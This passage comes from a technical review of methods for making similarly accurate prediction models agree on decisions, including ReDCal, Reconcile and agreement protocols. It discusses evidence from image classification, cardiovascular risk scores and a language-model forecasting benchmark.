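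That suggests listing as many thresholds as possible, which would also help a data scientist who doesn't know who will use the models. But with a long list, the aim is again to make the predictions agree. Suppose the list contains every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, and α is 0.005. If two predictions for a patient are more than 0.01 apart, at least one listed threshold lies between them, and at least one of the predictions is more than 0.005 away from that threshold. So the patient belongs to one of the groups that ReDCal looks for.

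There are 198 such groups, two for each threshold, because either model may have the higher prediction. When ReDCal stops, each group contains less than a fraction η of the population, so the predictions differ by more than 0.01 for less than 198η of the population. For this bound to guarantee near-agreement on 99% of the population, η has to be about 0.00005. With Brier scores of 0.2, the limit on rounds is then about 5 billion, compared with 6.4 million for Reconcile with ε = η = 0.01.

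If the list is short, ReDCal protects only the few decisions on it, but a long list requires it to do nearly everything Reconcile does and also calibrate the models.

### Disagreements that remain

Step 1 skips patients for whom both models forecast nearly equal losses. If those forecasts are wrong, the choice of action can still matter a lot. In the example where nobody was ill and the models predicted 0.49 and 0.51, both forecast a loss difference of only 0.02 between the actions. With α = 0.05, ReDCal therefore stops before its first round, even though the hospital loses 0 with one model and 1 with the other.

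A smaller margin would solve this case. With α = 0.01, ReDCal would lower f2 to 0, and the hospital would treat nobody with either model. But models can always disagree within whatever margin the hospital picks, and the limit on rounds grows in proportion to 1/α². Decision-calibrating each model on the whole population is a better remedy, because it would show that both predictions are far too high.

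The agreement guarantee also applies to each pair of actions separately. With two actions the models can disagree in only two ways, but with ten actions they can disagree in 90. These disagreements add up, so with ten actions and η = 0.01 the models could in principle still disagree about almost 90% of patients.

Du and colleagues extend ReDCal to more than two models by picking a base model and comparing all the others with it. Reconciling every pair would take a great deal of fresh data, and reconciling the models one after another could undo earlier agreements. In each round, they take the largest disputed group between the base and any other model, and patch whichever of the two is further off. For k models, this needs roughly k times as much data as for two.

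Even then, the other models need not nearly agree with one another, contrary to the paper's claim. Suppose the base model predicts 0.51 for everyone, a second model predicts 0.90 and a third predicts 0.49, with α = 0.05. The base and second models both recommend treatment. The base and third models disagree, but only within the margin, so the algorithm stops. The second and third models still recommend different actions for every patient, and the second forecasts a loss difference of 0.80.

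Some decisions, such as choosing a drug dose, have infinitely many possible actions, so ReDCal can't go through every pair of actions. Putting all patients with a disputed dose into one group doesn't work either, because a model's errors on different patients can cancel. Suppose f1 gives patient 1 a 100% chance of disease X and patient 2 a 100% chance of disease Y, and f2 gives the reverse. If each patient actually has a 50% chance of each disease, both models are right on average over the two patients, so the group average can't refute either one.

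As in Reconcile, Du and colleagues sort the disputed patients by which model gives the higher probability, separately for each outcome. They also group similar actions by rounding their losses. The amount of data needed still grows only polynomially with the number of outcomes, whereas it would grow exponentially if they treated every combination of rounded losses as a separate action. The tradeoff is that the limit on the rise in loss weakens from a multiple of β to a multiple of √β.

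### Combining models instead of making them agree

A hospital may not care whether its models agree if it can make good decisions with them. Globus Harris and colleagues offer two methods for doing this, developed for constrained choices such as routes and investments.

The first method needs access to the models' predictions. For each case, it follows the model that forecasts the best result for its own recommended plan. For example, a driver would look up each model's fastest route and take the one with the shortest forecast time.

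Without a correction, this rule favours models that happen to be too optimistic. Suppose two models recommend different routes that both take 30 minutes, and each forecast is 5 minutes too high or too low at random. The lower forecast is 25 minutes three times in four, and 27.5 minutes on average, so the driver will usually arrive later than forecast. The method therefore corrects each model on the cases where its forecast is the most optimistic. These corrections change which model is the most optimistic, so the method repeats the process.

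The combined forecasts are right on average, and the decisions do at least as well as the average of the best forecast for each case, up to a small error. This can be much better than always following any single corrected model, but the comparison is with the models after their correction. Globus Harris and colleagues acknowledge that correcting a model lowers its squared error but may not improve its decisions. Theorem 2.7 shows that Reconcile has the same problem.

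The second method avoids that difficulty. It needs only the original models' recommendations, which could also come from a doctor or from a company that keeps its predictions secret. It patches a single new model, h, until h's average predictions are right on the groups formed by its own recommendations and on those formed by each original model's recommendations.

Following h is then at least as good as following any of the original models, up to an error that depends on the calibration tolerance. Because h is calibrated on the groups formed by f1's recommendations, for example, it correctly forecasts the hospital's average loss from following f1. It also correctly forecasts the loss from following its own recommendations, and by its forecasts that loss is no higher than the loss from following f1. With d quantities of size at most M, the shortfall compared with any original model is at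 most 4dM times the calibration tolerance.

In the two-type example, this method reduces the loss to 0. ReDCal, which never checked the patients whom both models left untreated, stopped at 1/2. The original f2 recommended treating the healthy type and not the sick type, which was wrong for both but separated them. Calibrating h on these groups forces its predictions to 0 and 1, so the hospital treats only the sick patients.

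The result is one model, so the hospital no longer has to choose between f1 and f2. But another hospital that combined a different set of models could still get different recommendations for the same patient. Globus-Harris and colleagues say they aim to improve performance, not explicitly to end disagreement. Their guarantees also assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the training data.

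### Exchanging predictions or actions

So far both models have worked from the same record x. A doctor may also know things that aren't in the record, such as how a patient reacts to touch. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) describe a protocol in which a doctor and a model exchange predictions about each patient. The model predicts first, the doctor responds with another prediction, the model revises its own, and so on until the two predictions are within ε of each other. The outcome is later revealed to both.

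For this to work, each side's predictions must be right on average across all cases with the same pair of latest predictions, its own and the other side's. If both sides do this over a long enough series of patients, they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds for all but a fraction δ of the patients. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 2,000 rounds. The final predictions also have a lower squared error than either side's first predictions.

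In the version closest to ReDCal, the two sides exchange only recommended actions. They agree when each considers the other's action within ε of the best one. The limit on rounds falls to 1/(εδ), or 200 in the same example, and doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes.

This version has fewer rounds because it measures progress by the value of the decisions. Suppose the doctor recommends no treatment, and the model recommends treatment and predicts that it is better by more than ε. The model's predictions are calibrated on all patients for whom the two made this pair of recommendations, so treating them is better by more than ε on average. While the two still disagree about a share δ of patients, changes like this improve the average result by roughly εδ each time. Results lie between 0 and 1, so this can't happen more than about 1/(εδ) times.

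The calibration check here uses both the earlier recommendation and the new one. ReDCal lacks such a check when several hospitals share a model. Collina and colleagues also point out that in their own protocols both sides respond to each other, whereas Reconcile and ReDCal take fixed models as input.

They show how to turn any fixed model into one that satisfies the condition, whoever it talks to, but no such procedure exists for the doctor. A perfectly rational doctor with correct prior beliefs would satisfy the condition automatically, but whether real doctors come close is an empirical question. Even a conversation much shorter than 200 rounds would be demanding to repeat for every patient.

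Two sides can agree without having combined their information. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, give an example that translates easily to medicine. Two independent blood tests are each positive half of the time, and a patient is ill exactly when the results differ. The doctor sees one result and the model sees the other. Neither result alone changes the probability of illness, so both sides predict 1/2 and agree at once. With a threshold of 1/2 and a loss of 1 for each mistake, acting on this prediction has an average loss of 1/2. If they had shared the results, the loss would have been 0.

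Collina and colleagues identify a condition that rules out such cases. If a rule that uses both sides' information predicts better than a constant, then some rule that uses only one side's information must also do so, at least slightly. The blood tests violate this condition because neither result is useful without the other. Linear rules of limited size satisfy it, so the protocol's final predictions are about as accurate as the best linear rule that uses everything the two sides know, although neither side reveals its data.

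Even in this favourable case, the two sides need to go back and forth. Collina and colleagues construct an example in which the best possible rules are all linear, yet no way of combining the two sides' first predictions matches the accuracy of the best joint rule. Averaging two finished models, or patching them once against the data, can therefore miss information that a longer exchange would reveal. They also prove that when the two sides exchange actions, the resulting decisions do as well as a chosen class of policies that use both sides' information.

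### Training on the decision loss

All these methods repair or combine existing models. A hospital that knows its threshold before training could instead train a model to make good decisions. The best-known version of this approach, mentioned by Globus Harris and colleagues, is "Smart Predict, then Optimize" by Elmachtoub and Grigas. It replaces the usual training objective with one designed for the specific decision.

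Most training methods can't minimize the decision loss directly, because they improve a model in small steps, and a small change in a prediction changes the loss only if the prediction crosses the threshold. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore use a surrogate, a substitute objective that responds to small changes. The tailored scores of Buja and colleagues, which concentrate their weight around one threshold, serve a similar purpose.

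A model trained this way can give predictions that no longer work as probabilities. In the two-type example, predictions of 0.49 for the healthy type and 0.51 for the sick type give the lowest possible decision loss at a threshold of 1/2. Yet the hospital would expect a loss of 0.49 from these predictions, when its actual loss is zero. A doctor also couldn't use them to tell a patient her risk, and a second hospital with a threshold of 0.4 would treat everyone.

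It also doesn't stop equally good models from disagreeing. At a threshold of 1/2, the decision loss is the error rate. In the toy example of Marx and colleagues, four classifiers tie for the lowest error rate a linear model can reach, but they still lead to different actions.

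## What has been measured on real data

Du and colleagues tested ReDCal on ordinary photographs and images of skin lesions. In both cases, Reconcile lowered the Brier score on new images more than ReDCal did, but ReDCal lowered the decision loss more. So the two measures can rank methods differently on real images as well as in constructed examples. The published graphs show the direction of each difference but not its exact size.

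### Photographs with random losses

ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, such as dog breeds and kinds of tool. Du and colleagues took two pretrained models, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, and used 40,000 labelled photographs to patch them and 10,000 to test them. Each of the 500 runs had 100 randomly chosen classes, ten possible actions and a new loss function. The researchers drew the loss for each combination of class and action from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

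The experiments compared Reconcile, ReDCal, decision calibration alone, and decision calibration followed by ReDCal. ReDCal took about as many rounds as Reconcile and reduced the test loss further. Decision calibration followed by ReDCal reduced the loss more than decision calibration alone, and it reduced the Brier score the most of the four.

The comparison with Reconcile is uneven because ReDCal receives the loss function used in the test and Reconcile doesn't. That information very likely helps. Decision calibration receives it too, so the further improvement from adding ReDCal is better evidence that reconciling actions is useful in itself.

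Random losses also make mistakes between similar classes unusually harmful. Suppose a model is certain that a photograph of a basset hound shows a beagle. The action chosen from its prediction depends only on the losses for beagles, which are independent of those for basset hounds, so its expected loss is 0. The best of ten actions for a basset hound has an expected loss of about −1.54, so the mistake raises the loss by about 1.54 on average, the same increase as if the model had mistaken the dog for a toaster.

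In medicine, diseases that look alike often call for similar treatment, so confusing them may do little harm. The harm is serious when they call for opposite treatments, as a harmless mole and a melanoma do. Random losses don't reflect either pattern, so the size of the improvement on ImageNet can't be used to predict the size of the improvement in a hospital.

Du and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. ReDCal had the lower test loss each time, although with 1,000 classes it needed more rounds than Reconcile.

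The tests on new photographs matter more here than the theorem. Du and colleagues set the calibration tolerance β to 0.00001, which is smaller than the weight of a single photograph among 40,000 (0.000025). The patched models therefore have to match the sample averages far more closely than the sample can match the population averages. A close fit to those 40,000 photographs is little evidence of a close fit to others, so only the results on the 10,000 test photographs show whether the improvement carries over.

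### Skin lesions

The second experiment, in which the only decision was whether to treat, is closer to the hospital example. It used HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 images of pigmented skin lesions, each with one of seven diagnoses. Du and colleagues trained two neural networks, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, which each gave the right diagnosis about 88% of the time. They set aside 20% of the images for patching the models and another 20% for testing.

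Du and colleagues took their losses from a function that Zhao and colleagues had based on medical knowledge, then added fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of ten runs. How well the noisy losses still reflect that knowledge depends on the scale of the original losses. If the loss for leaving a melanoma untreated were 1 higher than the loss for treating it, the noise would reverse their order in about 24% of draws, but if the difference were 5, it would almost never do so.

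As before, ReDCal lowered the decision loss more than Reconcile did, but Reconcile lowered the Brier score more. Du and colleagues add that Reconcile may even raise the average loss on the test images. This is the harm described in Theorem 2.7, but with trained models and real diagnoses. They made the same remark about ImageNet in their 2024 preprint, but in the published paper they make it only about skin lesions.

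The experiment had only ten runs, all with the same pair of networks. The shaded bands in the graphs show one standard error across runs, so they mostly reflect the changing noise in the losses, not how the result would vary with other networks or other patients. ReDCal may also act on very small groups. With about 2,000 images for patching and η = 0.01, a group may contain only 20 lesions, and a rate measured on 20 cases can easily be off by 0.1.

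The graphs show a "loss gap". For the skin lesions, this is a method's loss minus the loss of someone who knew every diagnosis in advance, so it includes losses that nobody could avoid using the images alone. This doesn't affect the comparison between methods, because the same amount is subtracted from each, but we can't tell how close ReDCal came to the best decisions possible from the images.

Neither experiment uses losses taken from practice, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that they provide no examples of domain-specific loss functions. Both experiments start with ordinary trained models, rather than models that nearly agree, and compare the effects of different repairs. The results provide evidence that Reconcile can be the worse choice for a known decision, but neither experiment measures how much the losses of two nearly agreeing models usually differ.

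### Risk scores that move patients across a threshold

Medical risk scores come with thresholds that doctors use. In *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) applied 19 models to the records of 3.66 million patients from 391 English general practices to predict each patient's risk of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years. Twelve were machine learning models, and the other seven were statistical models, including QRISK3, an established British score.

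By the usual measures the models were almost equally good. All had a Brier score of about 0.03 and a C statistic (a version of the AUC) of about 0.87. But patients to whom QRISK3 gave a risk of about 10% got very different predictions from other models:

| Model | Predicted risk for patients at 9.5–10.5% by QRISK3 |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression (Caret software) | 2.2–5.8% |
| Neural network (Caret) | 2.4–7.2% |
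| Random forest (Caret) | 2.9–9.2% |
| Random forest (Sklearn software) | 3.1–9.3% |

QRISK3 put 223,815 of the test patients above the 7.5% treatment threshold. If another model were used, 57.8% of them would fall below the threshold, and 13.6% of the 691,664 patients QRISK3 put at or below it would move above it.

These models had similar accuracy, but their predictions did not nearly agree. The study therefore shows how much decisions can differ between similarly accurate models. It doesn't show that nearly equal predictions lead to different decisions, which is the claim Du and colleagues' work addresses.

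Because the disease is uncommon, a model can make errors that change many treatment decisions but barely change its Brier score. If a patient's true risk is 10% and a model predicts 5%, her expected squared error rises by 0.05² = 0.0025. Suppose the model makes this mistake for everyone whom QRISK3 puts above 7.5%, about a quarter of the patients. Its Brier score then rises by only 0.0006, too little to show at two decimal places, although all of these patients would lose the treatment.

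The C statistic can fail to detect the problem because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a risk of between 50.2% and 50.3% for everyone who develops the disease and 50% for everyone else. Its C statistic is perfect even though its probabilities are of no use to a doctor.

Most patients in this study leave their practice, or the data end, before ten years have passed, which statisticians call censoring. Much of the disagreement between models arises because many common machine learning models ignore censoring and count a patient who moves away as someone who stayed healthy.

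Suppose 1,000 patients have a ten-year risk of 10%, spread evenly over time, and half of them leave after five years. The records will contain all 50 cases among those who stay, but only about 25 of the 50 among those who leave. A model fitted without accounting for this censoring would estimate the risk at 7.5% instead of 10%. The effect can be much larger in the real data, because only 0.45 million of the 3.66 million patients remained after Li and colleagues removed the censored ones.

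When the neural network and QRISK3 disagreed, the network's prediction was therefore almost always lower. For 95% of patients, it was between 23.2 percentage points lower and 0.1 points higher than QRISK3's. When Li and colleagues compared predictions with observed rates, the models that ignored censoring had predicted rates that were too low. This supports Roth and colleagues' argument that a large disagreement lets us refute at least one model. The 57.8% figure also partly counts errors that a routine check would have found, so it isn't the share of patients whose treatment depends on an arbitrary choice between good models.

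Censoring doesn't fully explain the differences between models. The same kind of algorithm gave different individual predictions in different software packages, and adding predictors did not make the models more consistent. Removing the censored patients changed the size of the differences but not how much those differences varied from patient to patient.

A model's predictions also depend on the sample used to train it. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) found through simulations and case studies that a patient's estimated risk often varies considerably with the training sample, especially because many medical models are built from small data sets. They also found that this instability eventually appears as miscalibration in new patients.

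Suppose every patient's true risk of a disease is 10%, but chance patterns in a small sample lead a model to predict 7% for some patients and 13% for others. A hospital that treats patients above 12% would treat the second group, though only 10% of them would develop the disease. A model trained on a different sample would have given the higher predictions to different patients. The hospital can see the problem without knowing anyone's true risk, because the disease rate among the treated patients is lower than the model predicted.

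A model's confidence interval can be much narrower than the range of risks that another model gives the same people. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (2019) compared QRISK2, the predecessor of QRISK3, with five alternatives. For women with a QRISK2 risk of 3–4%, the average 95% confidence interval ran from 3.3% to 3.6%, but one alternative gave 95% of these women a risk between 1.5% and 6.1%. For women with a QRISK2 risk of 19–20%, the same alternative's range was 9.6% to 34.6%. The confidence interval measures how precisely the data determine QRISK2's estimates, assuming that QRISK2 is the right model to use, so it doesn't include any uncertainty about that assumption.

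### Small differences near the threshold

*Do population-level risk prediction models that use routinely collected health data reliably predict individual risks?* (2019) compares QRISK3 with a model that also allows risk to vary between general practices. These two models come closer to near-agreement. The table shows how many patients the second model puts above the 10% threshold for treatment.

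| Risk by QRISK3 | Middle 95% of predictions by the second model | Above 10% by the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5–7.5% | 5.3–9.4% | 1.0% |
| 7.5–8.5% | 6.0–10.7% | 6.0% |
| 8.5–9.5% | 6.8–12.0% | 19.7% |
| 9.5–10.5% | 7.6–13.3% | 46.0% |
| 10.5–11.5% | 8.4–14.6% | 75.6% |

For patients with a QRISK3 score of 8.5–9.5%, the two predictions nearly always differ by less than 3.5 percentage points, and usually by much less. Yet for about one in five of these patients, the predictions fall on opposite sides of the threshold. This share drops quickly further from the threshold, to one in a hundred for patients at 6.5–7.5%.

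These crossings may still add little loss. With losses of t and 1 − t as before, and t = 0.10, a wrong choice raises a patient's expected loss by the distance between her true risk and 0.10. For patients in the 8.5–9.5% group, that distance is at most about 0.02 if the true risk lies between the two predictions. With a fifth of them crossing, the group's average loss could differ by roughly 0.004. By comparison, even a doctor who knew each patient's true risk would have an average loss of about 0.09 close to the threshold.

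But both models may be wrong about the same patients. If some of those who cross the threshold have a true risk of 30%, perhaps because of a condition that neither model includes, leaving them untreated raises the expected loss by 0.20 each. We can distinguish these situations only by measuring the rate of disease among the patients who crossed.

Models can also disagree for a good reason. *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK* (2022) compares QRISK3 with a score that accounts for the fact that people may die of something else first. A patient who dies of cancer at 80 can't have a heart attack at 82, so a model that doesn't account for such deaths will overestimate the risk, especially for old and sick people. Depending on the risk category, the new score moved 21.0–69.1% of women to a lower category and 0.7–9.7% to a higher one. Among men, it moved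 27.1–57.4% down and 2.8–25.2% up. If the new score is right about competing deaths, many of these changes are improvements and it would be a mistake to count them as instability.

### From crossings to losses

Medical researchers have a measure that goes beyond counting crossings. Net benefit is the share of all patients whom a model correctly selects for treatment, minus a penalty for those it selects needlessly:

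net benefit = true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t).

At a threshold of 0.10, for example, nine needless treatments cancel out one correct one. If a share π of patients are ill, the decision loss equals (1 − t)(π − net benefit). For a given threshold and population, the model with the higher net benefit therefore has the lower decision loss. *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction* (2024) uses net benefit to compare a new score, QR4, with QRISK3 and with two baselines that any useful model should beat, treating everyone and treating nobody.

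Yusufujiang and colleagues recommend net benefit but don't report it for their five thrombosis models. We can calculate it from the rates they do report, at their threshold of 0.02:

| Model | AUC | Share of thromboses found | Share of healthy patients cleared | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 0.84 | 98% | 31% | 0.173 |
| Ridge regression | 0.84 | 100% | 0% | 0.172 |
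| Support vector machine | 0.82 | 100% | 0% | 0.172 |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 82% | 75% | 0.150 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 81% | 81% | 0.149 |

The support vector machine, like the ridge regression, puts every patient above the threshold, so using either is the same as testing everyone. The plain regression's small advantage over them is equivalent to finding about 14 more thromboses per 10,000 patients with no more needless tests, though rounding in the published rates could move this figure by about 10 either way.

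The neural network ties for the highest AUC but has a much lower net benefit than the support vector machine, whose AUC is lower. As noted earlier, the network's reported figures are inconsistent, so the size of this gap is doubtful. All five models were scored on the patients they were fitted to, which tends to inflate the scores of flexible models such as the random forest. Even so, AUC clearly wouldn't have been a reliable way to choose among these models.

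The size of a disagreement between predictions is also a poor guide to whether it changes the decision. One patient had a predicted risk of 0.36 from the plain regression, 0.37 from the network and 0.03 from the random forest. All three are above the threshold of 0.02, so the decision was the same despite a gap of more than 0.3. For another patient, described earlier, a gap of less than 0.02 changed the decision.

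### Forecasts and bets

Prediction markets offer a different kind of evidence, because a forecast there leads directly to a bet with a known payoff. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) present Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which language models forecast real events before they happen. The results cover 72,136 yes-or-no questions about 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025. About three-quarters of the events were in sports.

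For each question, a market sells a Yes contract that costs q and pays 1 if the answer is yes, and a No contract that costs about 1 − q and pays 1 if the answer is no. Yang and colleagues simulate a gambler who spends one dollar on every question, buying whichever contract has the higher expected payoff for that dollar according to the model. If the two prices add up to 1, the gambler buys Yes when the model's probability of yes is at least q, and No otherwise.

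The gambler therefore faces the hospital's decision with two differences. The threshold is the market price, so it changes from question to question, and a wrong choice has a different cost. If the true probability is p, a dollar spent on Yes returns p/q on average, and a dollar spent on No returns (1 − p)/(1 − q). Buying the wrong contract therefore lowers the expected return by

|p − q|/(q(1 − q)).

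The cost grows as the price approaches 0 or 1, in proportion to the weights of the log score. Suppose the price is 0.05, the true probability is 0.03, and two models predict 0.04 and 0.06. The first model buys No and gets back an average of $1.02 per dollar spent, while the second buys Yes and gets back an average of $0.60. Their predictions differ by 0.02, and their expected Brier scores by only 0.0008.

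A forecaster with a much worse Brier score can also earn more. If a Yes contract costs 0.50 and the true probability of Yes is 0.60, a forecaster who predicts 0.49 buys No and gets back an average of 0.80 per 1.00 staked. One who predicts 1.00 buys Yes and gets back an average of 1.20, despite an expected Brier score of 0.40, compared with about 0.25 for the first forecaster.

So do the rankings by Brier score and by return match in practice? Yang and colleagues evaluated 23 models and highlight five of them:

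| Forecaster | Brier score | Rank | Return per dollar | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | 1 | 0.943 ± 0.042 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 | 2 | 0.864 ± 0.052 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 | 3 | 0.909 ± 0.101 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 ± 0.007 | 4 | 0.883 ± 0.053 | 3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 ± 0.008 | 5 | 0.805 ± 0.040 | 5 |
| Market price | 0.187 ± 0.006 | – | 0.899 ± 0.043 | – |

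The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The best and worst models are the same by both measures, and eight of the ten pairs are in the same order. The two exceptions both involve Grok-4, which has a better Brier score than Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but a lower return. In both cases the intervals for the returns overlap widely, so chance could easily have produced the reversal.

Part of any mismatch may also come from how the two measures are averaged. Yang and colleagues average the Brier score within each event first, so every event counts equally, but they define the return as an average over all questions. An event with 100 questions therefore affects the return 100 times as much as an event with one question, while both affect the Brier score equally.

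No model made a profit. Even GPT-5 lost almost six cents per dollar, although its Brier score was slightly better than the market's. In Yang and colleagues' table, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have lower returns than the market baseline, even though they write that the leading proprietary models consistently outperform it. The baseline is a forecaster who repeats the market price and so sees no difference in value between the two contracts, and the stated rule is to buy Yes in a tie. Its 0.899 is therefore the average return per dollar from buying Yes on every question, not a measure of the market's skill.

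Every model also received the same search results and the current market prices, so its forecasts were not independent of the prices used as betting thresholds. A model that stays close to the price will have a good Brier score, but its bet depends on whether its forecast is just above or just below that price.

These models date from 2025, and there is little newer evidence on the question. *Foresight Arena* (2026) proposes another benchmark for forecasting agents, but its leaderboard is simulated, so it can't show whether real models would rank the same by score and by profit. It also collects published Brier scores for comparison. On the ForecastBench benchmark, the best language model scored 0.122 with access to the crowd's forecast and 0.136 without it, and the general public scored 0.121.

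These numbers are lower than GPT-5's 0.184 in Prophet Arena, but the questions were different and some questions are much easier than others, so the lower numbers don't show that these forecasters are better. *Foresight Arena* estimates that even a good agent would beat a busy market's Brier score by only 0.01 to 0.03. When differences in score are that small, a few bets at extreme prices can easily change how the forecasters rank by return.

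### What a direct test would need

Du and colleagues measure decision loss, but using losses they chose themselves. The studies of risk scores use real thresholds, but mostly count the patients who cross them without calculating the resulting losses. Prophet Arena has real payoffs, but it compares whole models, whose forecasts may differ widely on many questions.

A direct test would pick out the cases where two models nearly agree but recommend different actions, and then look at the outcomes. Existing data could support this. In the comparison of QRISK3 with the model that allows for differences between practices, QRISK3 gives 72,098 patients a risk of 8.5–9.5%, and the other model puts about 14,200 of them over the 10% threshold. With complete follow-up, the rate of disease among those 14,200 would have a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points, small enough to easily distinguish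 a rate of 9% from one of 11%. Censoring would make the estimate less precise, but standard survival methods can handle it.

Prophet Arena could do the same with questions on which two models' forecasts differ by at most 0.02 and lie on opposite sides of the price. Returns on bets at extreme prices vary so much that this would take many questions. In the example with a price of 0.05, the difference in expected return is 0.42 per dollar, and measuring it with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 1,300 independent questions. For ImageNet and the skin lesions, the researchers already have what they need to run Reconcile and compare the losses of the two resulting models with each other.
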